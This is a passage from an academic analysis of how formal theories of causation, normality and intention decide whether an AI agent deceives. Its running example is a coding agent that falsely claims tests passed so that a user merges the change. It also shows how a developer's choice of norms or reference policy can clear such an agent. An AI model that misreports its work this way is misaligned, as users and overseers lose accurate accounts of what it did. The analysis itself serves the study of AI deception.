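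Halpern and Hitchcock describe their disagreement with this view as being about where to draw the line between objective structure and selection. That choice affects verdicts about deception, though for many purposes it is a choice of words. On the definition used here, deceiving someone requires causing that person's decision. An agent that usually misreports to users who usually trust it can therefore deceive them on Lewis's view, but not on Halpern and Hitchcock's account with purely statistical defaults.

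They suggest a possible repair in a footnote about a dam that holds under abnormally heavy rain and saves a town from a flood. If dams typically hold, the dam's holding has no admissible witness and so does not count as saving the town. They propose making the dam's typical behavior depend on the rain, because it would not be atypical for a dam to break in such weather. Making the agent's typical report depend on whether the tests would run does not help in the same way, because the agent misreported 80% of the time when they would not run, so the more specific default is still to misreport. The repair works for the dam because heavy rain makes breaking less surprising, whereas tests that would not run make an honest report from the agent more surprising.

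A better repair adds a variable for where the habit came from. Let E be 1 if the developer's training encouraged false reports and 0 if it did not, and let R = E. Suppose most developers avoid such training, so the default for E is 0. The world in which E, R, C and B are all 0 then contains nothing unusual, so it is more normal than the actual world. That all-zero world is a witness for E = 1, so the training is a cause of the merge.

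Under the 2005 version of the Halpern-Pearl definition, the report is also a cause, because the merge still depends on R when we set E to 0 as the contingency. Halpern's 2015 version requires variables in the contingency to keep their actual values. The witness for the report would have E = 1 and R = 0, a world in which the agent was trained to misreport but didn't. That world violates R = E and is less normal than the actual one, so only the training is a cause. If most developers trained their models to misreport, E = 1 would be the default, and the merge would again have no cause.

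### Two ways of combining the norms

Halpern and Hitchcock give a reason for the double test when they explain why some worlds should be incomparable. They mention cases where different types of normality are in play. When a false report is common but forbidden, the actual world is more normal than the witness by frequency but less normal by the rules, so the two worlds are incomparable. When the report is rare but required, both rankings are reversed and the worlds are still incomparable. When it is common and permitted, the worlds tie under the rules and the actual world is more normal by frequency, so the witness is less normal. The normality condition excludes the witness in all three cases.

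The report is therefore a cause under the double test only if it is a cause both by frequency and by rule. Either a habit of misreporting or an instruction to misreport is enough to keep an agent's report from counting as a cause. The double test is this lenient because the normality condition rules out a witness that cannot be compared with the actual world, just as it rules out a less normal one. Someone who gives two conflicting norms equal weight, and so declines to rank the worlds, reaches the same verdict as someone who thinks the false report was normal in every way.

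We could instead accept a witness if it is at least as normal by either norm. The report would then be a cause in all three cases where the norms disagree. But this relation is not a normality ordering, because it need not be transitive. In the incomplete reviews by GPT-5.6 Terra that Smyth and colleagues analyzed, about 56% of reports were silent about the gap, 34% made a false claim and 10% admitted the gap. By frequency, a false claim is more normal than an admission. By a rule that requires disclosure and treats a false claim as worse than silence, an admission is more normal than silence. If either norm were enough, transitivity would make a false claim at least as normal as silence, yet it is less normal than silence by both norms.

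The rule-first test avoids this problem, using the rule to judge forbidden and required reports and frequency to judge permitted ones. It also helps with colleagues, because the prescriptive norm alone counts too many of their silences as causes. Suppose a colleague is free to read the log but nobody has asked her to. The rule ranks reading the log and leaving it alone equally, so the world in which she reads it and speaks up is as normal as the actual one, and her silence is a cause of the merge. So is every other colleague's silence. In Halpern's hospital example, the omissions of the 99 doctors who had no duty to treat the patient would again count as causes. If frequency breaks the tie, those omissions are no longer causes, because doctors rarely treat patients assigned to somebody else.

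Beckers and Vennekens combine the norms in a similar way when they translate Halpern and Hitchcock's account into their own system. In the pens story, they give the professor a 0.7 probability of taking a pen, and add a norm, a second probability close to 0, for how often he ought to take one. The norm must be strictly between 0 and 1, because a norm of exactly 0 would make the actual world impossible. To find the worlds that are at least as normal as the actual one, they replace the frequency with the norm wherever a norm exists, then delete any alternative less probable than what happened.

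The alternative in which the professor takes no pen remains, because the norm makes it the more probable one. No such norm applies to the assistant, who takes a pen with probability 0.8, so the alternative in which the assistant takes none is deleted. So only the professor's act is a cause.

If we leave permitted reports without a second probability, this method gives the same six verdicts as the rule-first test. But a modeler could express permission as a norm of 0.5. An admission would then be just as probable as a false report, so it would survive, and a report that is common and permitted would be a cause. The verdict on such a report therefore depends on whether permission means that the rules add nothing to the frequency or that under the rules both options are equally normal.

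The rule-first test uses frequency to break ties, but not to rank worlds that the rules leave incomparable. If a gap in the specification leaves worlds incomparable, even a rare false report would not count as a cause, so it seems better to use frequency in those cases too.

The rule-first test also gets the company's exercise wrong. Like the prescriptive norm, and for the same reason, it does not count the planned false claim as a cause. *Audita* handled that case by separating causation from culpability, which neither way of combining the norms does.

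*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* warns that adding normality gives a modeler a lot of freedom. Someone who wants to deny that one event caused another can always choose an ordering in which the actual world is more normal than every witness. The last four columns of the table, for example, reach different verdicts from the same equation and the same facts about habits and rules. This freedom favors denying causation, because an ordering can exclude a witness but cannot add one that the equations do not provide. A developer can therefore look for an ordering that clears its agent, while a critic can only argue for keeping causes that the equations already contain.

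### When the user has a duty to check

Suppose the project requires whoever merges code to read the agent's log first. This rule makes C = 1 the user's default. The witness for her omission, (1, 1, 0), is then more normal than the actual world, since it differs only in that she reads the log as required. Her omission is a cause whether the rules forbid, permit or require the agent's false report.

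If the rules also forbid the false report, the report is a cause too. The two witnesses are incomparable because each removes one breach and leaves the other, as with the heat wave and the broken promise in the flowers case. To say which event is the better cause, we have to weigh the two breaches against each other.

We may also have judged the agent and the user by different norms. The table shows the causes if the agent usually misreports, breaking its rules, and the user usually leaves the log closed, though she has a duty to open it.

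| | User's default from her habits | User's default from her duty |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent's default from its habits** | No cause | Only the unopened log |
| **Agent's default from its rules** | Only the report | Both |

In the most troubling result, at the top right, the user's omission is the only cause of her false belief. We get this result by judging the agent by what it usually does and the user by what she ought to do. A developer that trains the habit and then warns users about it benefits from this combination. The normality ordering doesn't rule it out, so a modeler who uses different norms for the agent and the user should have to justify the difference.

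When both events are causes, we could weigh the breaches in several ways. We could borrow the order of fault, from carelessness to malice, that Halpern and Hitchcock use for Anne and Bob, though we would have to decide how much fault an agent can have. We could also compare the two departures directly, as Halpern and Hitchcock do with arson and lightning. We would judge that a false report is a greater departure than an unopened log, and that an honest report is more to be expected than an opened log, so the false report would be the better cause. With probabilities, the second judgment would follow from the first, but with Halpern and Hitchcock's levels of plausibility it need not.

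We could also rank the two witnesses by frequency. Suppose the agent misreports 80% of the time and the user independently opens the log 10% of the time. The witness for the report, in which the agent admits the truth and the log stays closed, has probability 0.2 × 0.9 = 18%. The witness for the user's omission, in which the agent misreports and the user opens the log, has probability 0.8 × 0.1 = 8%. The first is more normal, so the report is the better cause. If the agent misreported 95% of the time, the probabilities would be 4.5% and 9.5%, and the user's omission would be the better cause. So even if the agent's habit cannot stop its report from being a cause, it can still make the report a worse cause than the user's omission. Anyone who thinks the habit should not excuse the agent has reason to reject this way of ranking the witnesses.

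### Scoring causes by degree

So far, an event either has an admissible witness or doesn't, and the ordering at most ranks the events that do. Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017) instead give each cause a score between 0 and 1 in *Normality and actual causal strength*. They assume that people judge a cause by imagining alternatives at random, and that normal possibilities come to mind more often than abnormal ones. An event's score is what we get by repeating the following steps many times.

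1. Imagine that the event happens, with probability p, or that it does not, with probability 1 − p. The more normal the event, the higher p is.
2. If it does not happen, keep the other conditions as they actually were and check whether the outcome disappears. This tests whether the event was necessary.
3. If it does happen, let the other conditions vary as they normally would and check whether the outcome still occurs. This tests whether the event was sufficient.

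The score is the proportion of repetitions in which the event passes its test. In the long run this is

strength = (1 − p) × necessity + p × sufficiency.

The coding case has two events that are both needed for the outcome, since B = R × (1 − C) equals 1 only if the agent misreports and the log stays closed. Each event is fully necessary, so its necessity is 1. Each is sufficient only if the other also happens, so its sufficiency is the probability of the other event, q. The formula becomes 1 − p + pq, or 1 − p(1 − q). Icard and colleagues write it as P(C)P(A) − P(C) + 1, where C is the event we are scoring and A is the other one. (Their C is not the variable for the log.)

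Suppose P(R = 1) = 0.8 and P(C = 1) = 0.1, so the log stays closed with probability 0.9. In 80% of repetitions we imagine that the agent misreports, and the merge follows in 90% of those. In the other 20% we imagine that it admits the truth, and the mistaken merge never happens. The report therefore scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 = 0.92. The unopened log scores 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.82. The table adds three more combinations. All the probabilities are invented, and the last two rows represent a user we expect to open the log because she has a duty to.

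| P(R = 1) | P(C = 1) | Score of the false report | Score of the unopened log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.145 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.28 | 0.98 |
| 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.955 | 0.905 |

Both events can score close to 1 because the scores are not shares of a fixed total. Each score is pq plus the probability that the event does not happen, so the less probable event scores higher. The report scores higher than the unopened log by P(C = 0) − P(R = 1), which is 0.1 in the top row and 0.85 in the second.

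If the agent habitually misreports, a norm based on its habits might put P(R = 1) at 0.8, while a norm based on a strict rule against misreporting might put it at 0.05. When users seldom open the log, changing from the habit to the rule raises the report's score by only 0.075 but lowers the unopened log's score by 0.675. A false report nearly always leads to a mistaken merge if nobody checks. The report is both necessary and almost sufficient for the merge, so it scores at least 0.9 however often the agent misreports. The unopened log leads to a mistaken merge only if the agent misreports. If we expect honest reports, leaving the log closed would usually have been harmless, so it gets a low score.

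The choice of norm for the agent therefore mostly affects how much of a cause the user is. A user who trusted an agent that is supposed to be honest has a score of 0.145, and one who trusted an agent that usually isn't honest has a score of 0.82, though both did the same thing. If we expect the user to check, as in the bottom two rows, the agent's rule instead raises the score of its report from 0.28 to 0.955 and hardly changes the user's score. A false report that a careful user would have caught is far from sufficient for the outcome, so its score depends much more on how unusual it was.

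Icard and colleagues combine statistical and prescriptive norms into a single notion of normality, citing evidence that both kinds affect people's judgments in similar ways. They leave open how much weight each should get. The weighting matters little for the agent whose users seldom check. If we set P(R = 1) at 0.4 as a compromise between the habit and the rule, the report scores 0.96, which lies between its scores of 0.92 and 0.995 under the separate norms. But the unopened log scores 0.46, so how strongly the user counts as a cause depends heavily on the weighting.

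### Why the score and the normality condition disagree

In the top row of that table, both the false report and the unopened log are usual, so under the normality condition neither is a cause. Yet both score above 0.8 in the measure of Icard and colleagues. In *Quantitative causal selection patterns in token causation*, Morris, Phillips and colleagues (2019) worked out what each theory predicts for two jointly necessary events. Halpern and Hitchcock only rank causes, so Morris and colleagues added assumptions to get numbers. In their version of Halpern and Hitchcock's account, an event with a probability above 0.5 scores zero. In the coding case, raising the probability of a false report from 0.49 to 0.51 therefore changes the report from the best cause to not a cause. In the measure of Icard and colleagues, the same change lowers its score from 0.951 to 0.949.

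The cutoff is only part of the explanation. The strength that Beckers and Vennekens assign to a cause has no cutoff either, but it still falls as the event becomes more usual. Because the merge needed both events, the strength of each is the probability that it does not happen. The false report has a strength of 0.2 if the agent misreports 80% of the time, and 0.95 if a rule puts the probability at 0.05. The unopened log has a strength of 0.1 in both cases. The choice of norm for the agent therefore changes only the agent's strength in their measure, while it mostly changes the user's in the measure of Icard and colleagues.

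The two measures differ by the sufficiency term, pq. In the top row of the table, pq is 0.72, and adding it to Beckers and Vennekens' strengths of 0.2 and 0.1 gives 0.92 and 0.82. Beckers and Vennekens only ask what would have happened without the event, as do Halpern and Hitchcock when they look for a witness. If the event is usual, the world without it is unusual and counts for little or nothing. Icard and colleagues also ask whether the event would have led to the outcome in other circumstances, and we consider that question more often when the event is habitual. An agent that always misreports is a weak cause or no cause if we ask only what an admission would have changed, but a strong one if we ask what its reports tend to bring about.

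The measure can still sometimes separate causes from background conditions. If oxygen is always present and someone strikes a match with probability 0.01, the match scores 1 and the oxygen scores 0.01, because oxygen alone hardly ever leads to fire. But if the probability of striking the match is 0.9, the oxygen scores 0.9. Under the normality condition, oxygen remains a background condition however probable the match is. The measure therefore differs most from the normality condition when everything needed for the outcome is usual, which is also when the condition identifies no cause of the merge.

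The two theories differ again when the project's badge also wrongly shows that the tests passed. If we treat the closed log as fixed, the report is sufficient but not necessary, because the badge would have misled her anyway. The necessity term is 0 and the sufficiency term is 1, so the report's score is P(R = 1), which is 0.8 under a habit of misreporting and 0.05 under a strict rule against it. The rule therefore makes the report less of a cause here, although it makes the report more of a cause when the report acts alone. Under the normality condition with the 2005 definition, the witness has neither a false report nor a false badge. Forbidding false reports makes this witness more normal, which raises the report's grade.

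Icard and colleagues tested this prediction, which they call abnormal deflation, because earlier theories had not made it. In their experiment on rules, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that a man named Billy caused an outcome. When the outcome needed both Billy's act and another person's, the average was 5.61 if Billy broke a rule and 3.37 if he didn't. When either act was enough, it was 3.25 if he broke a rule and 4.18 if he didn't. The same reversal appeared in a second experiment, where the acts were unusual instead of forbidden. The result for rules is hard to explain if people call someone a cause because they blame him, since in both kinds of case Billy was at least as much to blame when he broke the rule as when he didn't.

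In the coding case, the direction in which a norm moves each score is better supported than the exact scores. Morris and colleagues asked 999 people about a man who wins a dollar by drawing balls of the right colors from two boxes. They varied the probability of each draw over ten values, for a hundred combinations. When the man needed both balls, people rated a draw as more of a cause the rarer it was, and as less of one when the other draw was rare, as the measure predicts. But when either ball was enough, the probability of the other draw also affected ratings, although the measure predicts no such effect. The ratings also had nonlinear patterns that none of the theories they examined captured well. *Plural Causes*, a later paper on causal selection, nevertheless draws on the measure of Icard and colleagues and a related theory by Quillien and Lucas.

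## The comparison policy in tests of intention

A false report that caused the merge is deceptive only if the agent caused the merge intentionally. Formal tests of intention compare what the agent did with an alternative it could have chosen, so an evaluator who has settled on a normality ordering still has to choose the alternative. Like the ordering, the alternative can be based on the agent's habits or on its rules.

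### Two definitions of intention

Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, gave the test of intention on which Ward and colleagues built. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner assume that an agent assigns probabilities to the ways the world might be, assigns utilities to worlds, and maximizes expected utility. Their test needs a reference set, written REF(a), which contains the alternatives with which we compare the agent's action a. By doing a, the agent intends to affect the outcomes in a set O if O is part of some set O′ such that

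- with the outcomes in O′ fixed at the values a gives them, some action in REF(a) has at least as much expected utility as a, and
- no smaller part of O′ has this property.

Suppose Rufus stands between Louis and an inheritance, and Louis plants a bomb at the table where Rufus is having lunch with Sibella. If Rufus were certain to die anyway, Louis would do at least as well without the bomb, so he intends to affect whether Rufus dies. Louis would also have no reason to plant the bomb if both deaths were certain, but Rufus's death being certain is enough, so Louis does not intend to affect whether Sibella dies.

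To intend a particular outcome, the agent must also regard it as the best of the action's possible results. So a surgeon whose patient dies in a risky operation did not intend the death. Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, objects that an outcome may be good enough to aim at without being the best. Ward and colleagues describe a recommender system that gains whenever its user keeps watching. The best result for the system is that the user falls asleep with the app running. The system cannot bring this about, yet under the 2018 definition it intends the user to watch only in this case.

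Ward and colleagues therefore drop the best-outcome requirement. They compare whole policies and ask in which settings, meaning values of the exogenous variables, the agent intends an outcome. An agent that follows policy π intentionally causes an outcome in a setting if, for some policy π̂ in the reference set,

expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π̂ with the intended outcomes fixed as they would be under π,

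and no smaller set of outcomes or settings is enough. If a user would merge whatever the agent reported, fixing the merge in that setting changes nothing, so the agent does not intend it there. The reference policy also explains why, in the agent's own model, its decision is an actual cause of whatever it intentionally causes. It supplies the alternative decision for the but-for test.

### The coding agent against its rules and its habits

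Suppose the agent gets utility 1 if the user merges and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that the user does not open the log and would not merge if she knew the tests never ran. Misreporting then gives the agent utility 1.

| Reference policy | Worth with nothing fixed | Worth with the merge fixed | Did the agent intend the merge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit that the tests never ran, as the specification requires | 0 | 1 | Yes |
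| Misreport, as the model usually does | 1 | 1 | No |

If the test compares misreporting with the honest policy, the merge counts as the agent's reason for misreporting, because honesty becomes as good as misreporting only once the merge is certain. The result changes if the comparison is the usual policy, which is already as good as misreporting without any outcome being guaranteed. The empty set of outcomes then passes the test, so no set containing the merge can be minimal, and the merge does not count as the agent's reason.

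The result against the honest policy also holds if the user sometimes checks the log. If she opens it 10% of the time, misreporting has an expected utility of 0.9. Admitting has an expected utility of 0, which rises to 0.9 if the merge happens in exactly the cases where misreporting would have produced it. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, the agent therefore intends the merge in the settings where the log stays closed.

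The comparison with the habit is harder to reconcile with the exact definitions. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner do not allow REF(a) to contain a itself. If the agent can only misreport or admit, the reference set contains only the admission, so the agent intends the merge however often it misreports. Ward and colleagues describe the reference set as policies that the agent could have followed instead, but their inequality does not exclude π. If π is its own reference, the two sides are equal before we fix anything, so the agent never intends anything. For example, a man who regularly burns down his garages for the insurance would not count as intending to collect the money.

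A habit is a legitimate alternative when it is a different act with the same effect. Suppose our agent usually says nothing about skipped tests, and the user takes its silence to mean that the tests passed. This time the agent explicitly claims that they passed. Silence would also have been worth 1, so compared with silence, the agent did not make the claim in order to get the merge.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a man choosing between two jobs that each pay $1,000. He takes the one that would impress his girlfriend over the one that would please his parents. Compared with taking no job, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her. Compared with taking the other job, which everyone expected him to take, he intends only to impress her, because we treat the money as given. Comparing the false claim with habitual silence likewise treats the merge as given. This seems wrong, since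 the user merges only because the agent habitually keeps her uninformed.

Many habits are things an agent does only some of the time. Suppose a new version of the agent always misreports when the tests won't run, while the old version did so 80% of the time. The new policy is worth 1 and the old one 0.8, so the old policy is as good only if the merge is guaranteed. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test then implies that the new version intends to affect the merge. On Ward and colleagues' test, it intends the merge only in the 20% of settings where the old version would have admitted the truth. But individual runs of the two versions don't correspond to each other, so nobody could tell whether the agent intended a particular merge.

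### Several alternatives at once

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show that comparing the agent's choice with everything it could have done can fail, although it may seem fairer. In their example, Daniel, a philanthropist, gets 1 unit of utility for each school or clinic supported and loses 1 in overhead if he funds a program. One program supports 5 schools and 4 clinics, and another supports 2 schools and 5 clinics. He chooses the first, which is worth 8. If the 5 schools were certain to be supported anyway, the other program would be worth 9 and he would choose it, so comparing his choice with all his options implies that he intended to support only schools. Comparing it only with doing nothing implies that he intended to support both.

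Adding alternatives can also clear the coding agent of intent. Suppose the reference set for its explicit false claim contains both silence and admission. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test uses the best alternative at each step. Silence is worth 1 with nothing fixed, so by this test the agent did not intend to affect the merge. One misleading alternative that works as well as the false claim is enough for this result, even if the set also contains an honest one.

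Ward and colleagues require only that some policy in the set satisfy their inequality, and they do not make clear whether the minimality condition applies to that policy alone or to the whole set. If it applies to the whole set, the agent again does not meet the test for intention when the set includes silence. If it applies to one policy at a time, the comparison with admission is enough to show intention, whatever else the set contains.

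Their recommender example fits the second interpretation better. The system shows addictive content, and they conclude that it intends the user to watch. But content that matched the user's preferences would have kept the user watching just as reliably. If we count showing that content as an alternative policy and apply minimality to the whole set, the system did not intend the user to watch. Their conclusion therefore holds only if we apply minimality to each policy separately or leave the helpful policy out of the reference set.

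### The deception check

Sahbane and colleagues turned the definition of deception into an algorithm that takes a single reference policy as one of its inputs. For each possible setting, the algorithm computes whether the signaler intends to cause the target's decision relative to that policy, what both agents believe about the proposition, and whether the proposition is true. It returns "deceptive" as soon as one setting meets every part of the definition.

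In their war game, always defending counts as deceptive when the reference is the honest policy of retreating when weak. If we gave the algorithm "always defend" as the reference, it would return "not deceptive" for the same conduct. The algorithm checks every setting, but its result still depends on the reference policy.

Sahbane and colleagues also use the check during training, in a method called shielding. Training starts from a policy known to be safe. A better-performing policy replaces it only if it passes the check, and then becomes the new reference. The method learned the best honest policy in both of their small games. They acknowledge that it needs a safe starting policy. If training started from a policy that already misreported, the check would detect only what later policies gained by misreporting more.

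People can easily leave out the reference policy when they restate the definition. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026), for instance, gives the three clauses but omits the reference policy, which is needed to determine whether the first clause is satisfied.

### Two defaults and four verdicts

The test of intention compares the utility of what the agent did with the utility of a reference policy, which is a way of acting. This policy need not be statistically or prescriptively normal, and it differs from the normality ordering that Halpern and Hitchcock use, which ranks worlds. The two also apply to different models, since intention depends on how the agent sees its situation and the ordering depends on what actually happened.

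Another difference is that an ordering can only remove causes, whereas a larger reference set can add intentions. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine someone who can save Tom and Jim but ruin his new shoes, save George and keep the shoes clean, or do nothing. He saves George. If the reference set contains only doing nothing, he intends only to save George. If it also contains saving Tom and Jim, which society regards as the moral choice, he also intends to spare his shoes.

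An evaluator could therefore set the ordering by one norm and the reference policy by another. Suppose false reports are common but forbidden, and the user leaves the log closed by default. She falsely believes that the tests passed, and the agent does not, so the verdict depends on whether the agent intentionally caused the merge. In the table, the usual policy misleads her equally well.

| Ordering based on | Reference policy based on | Is the report a cause? | Did the agent intend the merge? | Deception? |
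|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Rules | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rules | Habits | Yes | No | No |
| Habits | Rules | No | Yes | No |
| Habits | Habits | No | No | No |

Only one of the four pairings gives a verdict of deception, so a developer can clear its agent by using the statistical norm in just one place. *AI Deception* defines deception by its effects. Under that definition, we don't need a reference policy for intention, and both rows with a rule-based ordering can count as deception.

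Combining a habit-based ordering with an honest reference policy gives the oddest result. The agent misreported in order to get the merge and got it in the way it intended, yet its report did not cause the merge. This cannot happen under Ward and colleagues' definition, which uses actual causation without a normality condition. Adding the condition creates the contradiction because it excludes the world in which the agent admits the truth, which is the world the honest policy leads to. Anyone who uses the honest policy to judge intention has good reason to accept that world as a witness for causation too.

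When a rule-based ordering is combined with a habit-based reference policy, the agent counts as having caused the merge without intending it. That may be the right description of an agent that misreports by reflex, but an agent that regularly misreports to get merges would also count as not intending them.

### Letting the agent supply the alternative

Ward and colleagues also give a behavioral test that needs no reference set. We make the outcome certain and see whether the agent acts differently. They told GPT-4 that the user might be having a heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, and it told the user to call for emergency help. When they added that an ambulance was already on the way, it recommended the aspirin, which suggests that it had intended the user to get help. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) uses the same procedure in its benchmarks. We could tell the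 coding agent that the change will be accepted whatever it reports, and see whether it still claims that the tests passed.

When two policies are tied, the result of this test still depends on which one is the agent's default. With the merge certain, misreporting and admitting are both worth 1, so an agent that cares only about the merge has no reason to change its report. If it keeps misreporting, it did not intend the merge according to the behavioral test, but it did according to the comparison with the honest policy. Ward and colleagues prove that the two tests agree only for an agent that departs from a baseline policy solely to get strictly more utility. Here, such an agent will start admitting the truth if its baseline is honesty, but not if its baseline is misreporting.

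Changing the prompt can also alter more than the outcome. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but it refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have recognized the instructions at first, or that the word "C-4" made it give more weight to avoiding harm. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises the related problem that it is hard to tell whether such an intervention has changed a model's beliefs or led it to play a role.

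Shkolnikov proposes comparing falsehoods that benefit a model with falsehoods that don't. For example, a model that traded on inside information can protect its gains by denying it, but one that didn't trade gains nothing by falsely confessing. If a model favors the falsehood only when it benefits from it, this is evidence that the advantage matters to it. For the coding agent, we could compare false claims that the tests passed with false admissions that it skipped tests it had in fact run. An agent that only loses track of its work should make both mistakes.

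### Where the alternative should come from

Definitions of harm also leave open how to choose the comparison. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) makes the default action an explicit input but gives no general method for choosing it. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) takes a default utility as given and notes that the judgment of harm depends heavily on it.

The agent's real options are a sensible starting point for choosing the comparison policy. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner do not count an action as intended if the agent could have done nothing else, as with an epileptic's seizure. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) withholds judgment about intention when the agent had too little agency, and looks for more evidence in similar scenarios. In the invented company, the agent admitted the truth in 20% of the cases where the tests would not run. This record shows that false reports were usual, but also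 that an honest report was possible.

But not every honest policy makes a good comparison. Suppose the agent could have run the tests, they would have passed, and running them would have reduced its utility by 0.1. Running them and reporting truthfully is then worth 0.9, and misreporting is worth 1. Holding the merge fixed does not close this gap, but holding the saved effort fixed does. On this comparison, the agent intended only to save effort, so it did not deceive the user, even though she merged because of its false report. Since the question is why the agent gave a false report, the best comparison is probably to do the same work and report truthfully that the tests never ran.

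Training history is a poor source for the alternative, as the arsonist example shows, but it is good evidence about what the agent wants. In the video game CoinRun, researchers trained one agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they put the coin directly in front of it, the agent still ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not its reason for going there. An agent trained with coins in varied places adapted. A coding agent may similarly have learned to write "tests passed" because graders rewarded the phrase, whatever users did next. If the phrase itself has a value of 1 to the agent and an honest report has a value of 0 even when the merge is certain, the agent would write the phrase either way, so it did not intend the merge. Using an honest reference policy therefore doesn't imply that every agent that habitually misreports intends the effects of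 its reports.

A habit can also have an aim. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) argues that agents that learn from reward without a model of the world can still have intentions. It suggests using the agent's own estimate of expected reward to look for something like disappointment. If the coding agent's estimate fell whenever a user opened the log, this would suggest it was aiming at the merge.

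The agent that wants only the phrase may still bring about the merge almost every time. Ashton calls such a near-certain side effect obliquely intended. The law in England and Wales can treat oblique intention as enough for murder, as when someone bombs his own plane for the insurance and kills the people aboard. If users leave the log closed 90% of the time, the agent obliquely intends the merge at any probability threshold below 0.9. Testing for oblique intention needs no alternative policy, but the agent must first directly intend something else, and testing for that does need one. Ward and colleagues' definition of deception covers only direct intention, so it would have to be changed to include such agents.

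Instructions raise the question of whether an intention is the agent's or the operator's. If the operator's instruction sets the reference policy, an agent told to end every report with "All checks passed" intends nothing by that line. Shkolnikov compares such a system to a person reading a misleading script, where the strategy comes from the script, not the reader. But Shkolnikov's definition of deceit also allows the objective to come from outside, so an instructed agent can still have the intention. The honest policy seems the better comparison here too. If the agent writes the line only to comply, honesty would still be worse for it even if the merge were guaranteed, so it did not intend the merge. If the operator told it to get the change merged by any means, honesty would be just as good for it once the merge was guaranteed, so it did intend the merge.

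## What people judge when frequency and rules point different ways

Halpern and Hitchcock leave the question of which norms influence people's causal judgments to experiments. Researchers have given people short stories in which a bad outcome requires two events, then asked whether each event caused it. The coding case has the same structure.

### The pens and the log-in policy

Early studies found that people are more willing to call an act a cause if the act was wrong. The philosopher Julia Driver suggested this might be because wrong acts are unusual. Knobe and Fraser (2008), in *Causal judgment and moral judgment*, separated wrongness from frequency with the pen story, in which assistants and professors both usually take pens but only assistants are allowed to. Participants were far more likely to say that Professor Smith caused the shortage than that the assistant did. Both acts were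 usual, so frequency cannot explain the difference.

To model the story with a normality ordering, let P be 1 if the professor takes a pen, A be 1 if the assistant does, and M be 1 if the receptionist has none left, so that M = P × A. Written as (P, A, M), the witness for the professor's act is (0, 1, 0) and the witness for the assistant's is (1, 0, 0). By the department's policy, the professor's witness is more normal than the actual world. The assistant's witness is exactly as normal as the actual world, because he may take a pen or leave it. A rule-based ordering correctly makes the professor's act the better cause, but it also makes the assistant's act a lesser cause.

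In *Following the FAD*, Livengood, Sytsma and Rose tested that second prediction with a similar story. A company's computer system crashes if two people log in at once, so the company has a policy about who may log in. The policy allows Lauren to log in but not Jane. They log in at the same time, and the system crashes. Online participants rated how much they agreed that Lauren caused the crash and that Jane caused it, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), with 4 as neutral.

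| Version of the story or question | Participants | Lauren | Jane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72 | 2.42 | 5.21 |
| Each participant rates only one woman | 69 | 2.41 | 4.94 |
| The system is designed for one user at a time | 52 | 2.08 | 5.44 |
| "Her action of logging in caused the crash" | 48 | 2.52 | 5.56 |
| No policy | 71 | 2.70 | 2.70 |
| No policy, question about the action | 43 | 3.33 | 3.33 |

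Participants tended to deny that Lauren caused the crash, although a rule-based ordering makes her a cause. Without the policy, both witnesses rank equally with the actual world, so the ordering makes both women causes, but participants tended to say that neither was.

A modeler could fix the first mismatch by treating whatever the policy allows as the default, which excludes Lauren's witness. But then her rating should rise when there is no policy, and it hardly changed. The policy mainly raised Jane's rating, from 2.70 to 5.21. The small change in Lauren's rating is also a problem for the causal-strength measure of Icard and colleagues, which implies that a rule against Jane's act should make Lauren less of a cause. If people judge the coding case in the same way, a rule against false reports will make them more willing to call the report a cause of the merge, but not much less willing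 to call the unopened log a cause.

Halpern and Hitchcock could reply that people discount a cause that has a rival of equal rank, which would explain why neither woman got a high rating when neither broke a rule. But they don't say how large the discount is, so the reply is hard to test against a rating of 2.70. Another reply is that people who chose 2 or 3 meant that Lauren was a weak cause. Livengood and colleagues answer that they asked how strongly people agreed with a statement, and that a number below "neutral" most naturally means disagreement.

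The answers also depend on what else the researchers ask. Participants who rated the computer system along with the two women tended to agree that it caused the crash, with a mean of 5.24, while the mean was 3.17 among participants who rated only the system. Halpern and Hitchcock would not expect this difference, because both groups read the same story and presumably had the same ideas about what was normal in it.

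### A person's habit and a group's habit

Knobe and Fraser showed that frequency is not the whole explanation, but it could still be part of it. Craig Roxborough and Jill Cumby changed the pen story so that assistants rarely took pens, while professors still usually did. They expected people to rate the assistant as more of a cause than in the original study, but found no significant difference. The professor's rating did differ between the two studies, which they took as evidence that frequency matters. Sytsma and colleagues distrusted the comparison because Roxborough and Cumby had made it only after seeing their results. It also compared students in two countries, and one sample had only 18 people.

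They ran six studies of their own, all on versions of the pen story.

| Study | Participants | What varied | Effect on causal ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 151 | How usual pen-taking is in each group | None found |
| 2 | 183 | The same, in a story that mentions no rules | None found |
| 3 | 216 | How often each character takes pens himself | Higher for a habitual taker |
| 4 | 167 | The same, in a story that mentions no rules | Higher for a habitual taker |
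| 5 | 198 | As in study 3, with a rewritten story | Higher for a habitual taker |
| 6 | 760 | Both the group's habits and the character's own | Only his own habit mattered, in the same direction |

In one version of study 3, Professor Smith rarely takes pens and the rules forbid him to, while John, the assistant, regularly takes them and has permission. Smith's act is abnormal by both frequency and rule and John's by neither, so every way of ranking worlds considered so far makes Smith's act the better cause. But participants rated John significantly higher than Smith.

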